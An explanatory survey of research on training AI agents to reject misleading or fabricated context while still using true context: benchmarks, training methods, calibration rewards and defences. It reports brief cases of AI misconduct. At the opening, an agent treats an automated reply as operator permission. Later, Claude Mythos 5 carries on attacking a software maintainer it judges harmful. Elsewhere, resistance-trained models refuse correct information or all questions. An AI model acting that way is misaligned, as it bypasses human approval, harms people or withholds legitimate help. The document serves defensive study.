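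An agent that asks a question because an action might do serious harm should wait in a safe state until a person with the authority to approve that action has answered. In AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra often mistook an automated reply for its operator's permission.

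## Training models to tell misleading context from useful context

Training has to teach a model to reject false context while still accepting true context, and a fair test has to measure both. A model that avoids being misled by ignoring everything it reads can't use a search result, a map or a correction.

### Why a test needs true context

Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions by itself and knows which 70 those are. Someone then adds a note to each question, suggesting an answer.

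| Policy | Score if all notes are true | Score if all notes are false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every note | 70% | 70% |
| Believe every note | 100% | 0% |
| Believe a note unless sure of a different answer | 100% | 70% |

On a test with only false notes, the model that ignores every note gets the same score as the model that uses its judgement. The table also shows that judgement can't help the model reject a false note on the 30 questions it can't answer. An invoice agent always has this problem when it looks up an account number, because it doesn't already know the number.

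Studies of this problem measure three abilities that are easy to confuse: stating calibrated confidence, rejecting a false claim, and choosing the right action. An invoice agent might be well calibrated, so that it is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure of a new account number, but still make the mistake of paying at that confidence. Another agent might believe every forgery but still act safely because it holds every payment to a new account.

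### Balancing resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed what goes wrong when training rewards only resistance. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply y received a score

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over all the replies that followed it

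where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply therefore scored well if it led to right answers later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and cases where it should give way.

The test also had equal numbers of both cases. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they trained.

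| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resistance training left the model almost unable to accept corrections. It also didn't help this model keep right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions. The trade-off is clearer in a smaller model, Mistral-7B, where resistance training raised the share of right answers kept from 25% to 65% and cut the share of corrections accepted from 66% to 22%.

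The balanced models seem to have learned to compare how plausible they find the two answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing plausibility is a sensible rule for trivia, but it gives little protection against a falsehood the model already finds plausible.

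### Four versions of every question

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, extended this idea in August from debates to any information that accompanies a question. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions, of which 800 come from existing tests and 200 are new. Each question appears in four versions:

- **Clean:** the question alone.
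- **Misleading:** the question with a note that supports a plausible wrong answer.
- **Correct:** the question with a similar note that supports the right answer.
- **Irrelevant:** the question with a similar note that contains no clue.

One question is about the fuel cost of a round trip. The right answer is $48, and the misleading note gives $24, the one-way cost. The question and its right answer stay the same in all four versions, so a change in the score must come from the note.

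The main measure is the share of right answers that the misleading note turns wrong:

SC2W = (questions right when clean and wrong when misled) / (questions right when clean)

For example, Qwen3-4B answered 945 clean questions correctly and got 331 of those wrong after a misleading note, so its SC2W is 331/945, or 35.0%. All 23 models tested lost some right answers this way. The rate was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The newest models, such as GPT-6, weren't in the test.

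The note's apparent source mattered greatly. Qwen3-4B abandoned 60.9% of its right answers when an answer key contradicted them, but only 14.3% when a user did. GPT-5.5 abandoned 25.5% when retrieved documents contradicted them and none when users did. This resembles the deference to labels in the lunar habitat and in trivia tests.

### Training on matched pairs

The training method, called SCOPE, uses 5,000 other questions in the same four versions and works as follows:

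1. The untrained model answers the questions, and the researchers look for ones where a misleading note leads it to a wrong answer.
2. They keep that wrong answer as the rejected response. The preferred response is normally the model's own right answer to the clean question. If it has none, the researchers give the same model a private hint, and discard any response that mentions the hint.
3. They attach the same pair of responses to all four versions of the question.
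4. They train the model to favour the preferred response, giving each version equal weight:

L = ¼ (L_misleading + L_clean + L_correct + L_irrelevant)

Each term is the standard preference loss, which earlier defences against planted commands also use. Only the choice of training pairs is new. The pairs come in sets of four, with 1,393 sets for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The comparison included a written warning that context may be unreliable, ordinary training on the preferred responses alone, and preference training on the misleading version alone, which is pure resistance training. The first four figures in each row are accuracies, where higher is better. For SC2W, lower is better.

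| Model and method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Written warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Preferred responses only | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| Resistance only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
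| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Written warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Preferred responses only | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| Resistance only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

The Llama results support balanced training. After resistance training, a correct note lowered the model's accuracy from 70.9% to 56.4%, so the model had apparently learned to reject notes whether or not they were correct. On a test with only clean and misleading questions, this model would have scored about as well as the one trained with SCOPE.

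SCOPE's advantage over the simpler methods is otherwise modest. A written warning needs no training and came within two points of SCOPE's SC2W on both models. But with SCOPE, accuracy on the other three versions didn't fall. Sun and colleagues say that SCOPE roughly halved SC2W on both models, which is true for Qwen, but it reduced Llama's by only about a third.

When the researchers attached unrelated pairs instead of matched ones, Qwen's SC2W rose from 16.3% to 23.6%. Leaving out only the correct-note pairs lowered SC2W slightly, to 15.7%, but accuracy with correct notes fell to 96.6%. SC2W is therefore not enough to judge the method, because the version with the lower score makes worse use of true information.

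It is less clear that SCOPE teaches a model to use context. The preferred response is the same in all four versions, and 94% of Qwen's preferred responses came from the clean question. The training therefore rewards the model for reaching its own answer whatever the note contains. Llama gained 9.0 points from a correct note before training and 8.0 points afterwards, so SCOPE preserved the model's use of true notes without improving it. SC2W leaves out every question the model can't answer alone, so it doesn't cover cases like the invoice agent's.

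The skill carried over only partly to other tests. Sun and colleagues gave the trained models 300 questions from each of three outside benchmarks. On school mathematics with irrelevant details, SCOPE raised Llama's accuracy from 80.7% to 90.7%, though resistance training did nearly as well, at 90.0%. Another benchmark measures how often a model repeats a user's mistaken belief. SCOPE left that rate at 18.0% for Qwen and moved it from 14.3% to 14.0% for Llama, although both models became a little more accurate on the test.

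### Harder cases, with true and false text mixed together

A real search result often contains both useful and false statements. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,300 examples of this kind. An answer earned +1 if it was right, complete and free of planted material, and −1 if it adopted a false statement or obeyed a planted command. Other failures, such as an unnecessary refusal, earned 0.

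Training raised the share of fully successful answers only slightly, from 22.5% to 25.5% with an automatic rule as the judge and to 26.5% with another model as the judge. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The trained models also obeyed planted commands in 5.8% and 6.5% of cases, up from 5.1% before training, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

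The low success rates overstate how often misleading context misled the model. It gave a correct and complete answer in 85% of cases, but the scoring also counted a response as a failure if a false phrase appeared only in the reasoning, unless nearby words marked the phrase as wrong. A model could therefore fail for considering a false statement before rejecting it.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the September study of 14 models, also tested several kinds of further training, with limited gains. Instructing the models to verify results better balanced rejecting false results with using true ones. Better training methods may exist, but so far prompting has often worked nearly as well as training.

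### Training a model to state its confidence

An agent that can't tell whether a result is true can still report how unsure it is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found that web search and code tools affect this ability in opposite ways. They measured a small model's average confidence, with and without a tool, on questions it got wrong. Training it to use web search raised this figure from 88% to 95% on one set of questions and from 86% to 97% on another. Training it to run code lowered the figure from 97% to between 87% and 89% on three sets of mathematics problems.

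The researchers suggest that a program can fail visibly, with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. That is plausible, but the search tests used factual questions and the code tests used mathematics, so the difference in subject may explain part of the contrast. Even with code, the model was almost 90% confident in its wrong answers.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

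ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose an agent gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 50% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train search agents to answer correctly and state their confidence accurately. An earlier reward for this purpose gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error in the stated confidence q. A model with probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which makes that expected reward p². Raising p from 10% to 20% then adds only 0.03, so the model has little incentive to work on hard questions. With this reward, one model's accuracy on a test fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The model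 was still well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09, because it had learned to state low confidence when its answers were usually wrong.

Their own reward keeps a gap between right and wrong answers:

- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, stating q = p is still the best policy, and the expected reward becomes p + βp², so improving accuracy now always increases it. The table gives ECE before and after training with this reward. The models trained on questions from the first two sets, but not on SimpleQA-verified.

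| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.699 → 0.286 | 0.610 → 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.424 → 0.326 | 0.441 → 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.408 → 0.269 | 0.287 → 0.106 |

Accuracy rose or stayed within a point of its earlier level. The improvement carried over from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search, where the researchers report better calibration and nearly unchanged accuracy. In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on an easier set and from 0.692 to 0.573 on a harder one. The researchers trained another agent with the same reward for that test, so it shows that the method works with code, but not that a search agent's calibration carries over to it.

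These are solid gains for models of three to seven billion parameters, but the remaining errors are large. The invoice agent in the earlier worked example should check a message when the chance of forgery exceeds 3%, and a model whose confidence is off by 10 to 30 points can't apply that threshold. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for mathematics, in which software tells the model to trust a tool's result if a confidence score reaches a set level, but the rule's reliability depends on the score's accuracy. The tests by Xuan and colleagues used noisy search results, not deliberate falsehoods, so nobody knows whether the trained agents would become less confident when deceived.

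### Fabricated evidence

In *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues studied deliberate falsehoods. They wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles and attached fabricated evidence that models had revised until it looked credible. Seven other models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

The proposed defence requires no training. An analyst model first reads the evidence and writes a warning about its apparent purpose, which then appears before the evidence. The table shows average belief in the most subtle of the false claims.

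| Model | No evidence | Fabricated evidence | With GPT-4.1's warning | With Qwen2.5-72B's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.45 |

More capable models weren't safer. GPT-5 ended up nearly as credulous as GPT-3.5-turbo, and Qwen-turbo believed the subtle claims more when it reasoned first (4.05) than when it didn't (3.36). Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to check whether the evidence is coherent rather than whether it is true. Some increase in belief is reasonable, since a model that can't look anything up should give weight to evidence that seems credible.

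The warnings helped every model, though none returned to its original level of disbelief. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective warnings, but it had also fabricated the evidence, which may have made that evidence easier for it to recognise. The weaker results with Qwen's warnings are probably a better guide to how well the defence would work against falsehoods from an unfamiliar source.

Every claim in the study was false, so the results can't show whether the warnings help a model tell true evidence from false. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because the analyst's instructions call for a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, and genuine evidence for a true claim also does that. In a check of whether a model could recognise the purpose of the evidence, GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated items as supporting the claim, but this shows only that the evidence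 was relevant. The defence might just make models doubt everything, as resistance training did to Llama.

### Acting on a belief

Changing a model's belief doesn't always change what it does. Wan and colleagues took 800 cases where the fabricated evidence had turned GPT-5's right judgement into a wrong one, and asked it for practical advice on the subject. Its advice changed in only 29% of cases. It is more dangerous when a model judges an action harmful but takes it anyway. In the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 could answer that an attack on a software maintainer would be harmful and still carry on with it.

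Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained models to close such a gap. Their agents solve visual puzzles by gathering evidence. Before each action, they write down which answers are still possible. In one puzzle, an object lies under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups until it is ready to name the right one. If two cups remain possible, it should lift another before answering.

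The training uses a simulator that is programmed with the puzzle's rules and can calculate which answers the evidence still allows. With two cups left, lifting one earns a reward near zero, while naming either earns about −7, even if the guess is right. An ordinary reward for correct answers would reinforce the lucky guess.

Before training, three vision-language models often answered too soon. When the evidence was insufficient and their notes still listed several possible answers, they committed to one in 3% to 68% of such turns, depending on the model and test. After training, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points across three benchmarks, two of which the models had not seen in training.

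The trained agents had learned to wait until they had enough evidence, but not to interpret it better. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before, and their notes weren't consistently more exact. This is encouraging for agents that face deception, because it shows that training can improve the choice of action separately from belief. But the evidence in the puzzles was always true. An agent that acts faithfully on its beliefs will also act on false ones, and gathering more evidence helps only if the attacker doesn't control that evidence too.

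Software can also make a model check its answers without any training. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on mathematics problems with a tool that sometimes returned one wrong result. Haiku answered 72.4% of the affected problems correctly and Sonnet 81.5%. When the software made them review each answer before submitting it, both reached 100%. When calling a checker was optional, they scored between 79% and 85%, mostly because they seldom called it.

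Unusually, this study also measures false distrust, the share of trials in which an agent wrongly flags a correct tool result. With the compulsory review, each model made this mistake in one of 31 trials, and neither lost accuracy. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. The task also made wrong tool results easy to correct, because the models could redo most of the calculations themselves and the tool gave the right result if they queried it again.

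### Attackers who adapt, and physical sensors

Training has improved each of the three abilities somewhere, but no single model has shown all three.

| Study | Models trained | What improved | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | Rejecting false claims and accepting true ones | Tools and actions |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | Rejecting false claims without losing true ones | Questions the model can't answer alone |
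| Xuan and colleagues | Three Qwen models, 3B to 7B | Stated confidence | Deliberate falsehoods |
| Sin and colleagues | Three vision-language models | Waiting for enough evidence | False observations |

None of these studies used an attacker who adapted to the trained model. Sun and colleagues finalized their misleading notes before training, and the persuaders in the 2024 study followed set strategies. Wan and colleagues had their fabricated evidence revised in response to a reviewer, but not in response to the warnings meant to counter it. Some tests of planted commands and adversarial patches did let the attacker adapt to the defended model. A stronger attacker drastically changed the results for planted commands, so the figures for selective trust probably describe the easy case.

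None of these studies tested whether suspicion learned from text carries over to physical sensors either. SCOPE's training and tests used only text. Sin and colleagues trained agents that looked at images, but the images were accurate.

This training may transfer poorly to attacks on sensors. SCOPE relies on questions that a model can answer without the note, but a robot can't work out where a cup is without its camera. An adversarial patch also corrupts the vision encoder's output before it reaches the language model, and training the language model on text wouldn't change that encoder. The skill of comparing one source with another, such as a camera image with joint readings, might still carry over.

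A direct test would adapt the four versions to a robot. The same task would come with an undisturbed camera image, a forged one, a correct reading from a second sensor, and a harmless change in the scene. Researchers could train a model on text alone, then measure how often it rejects the forged image, how often it still uses the correct reading, and whether the arm moves safely in each case.
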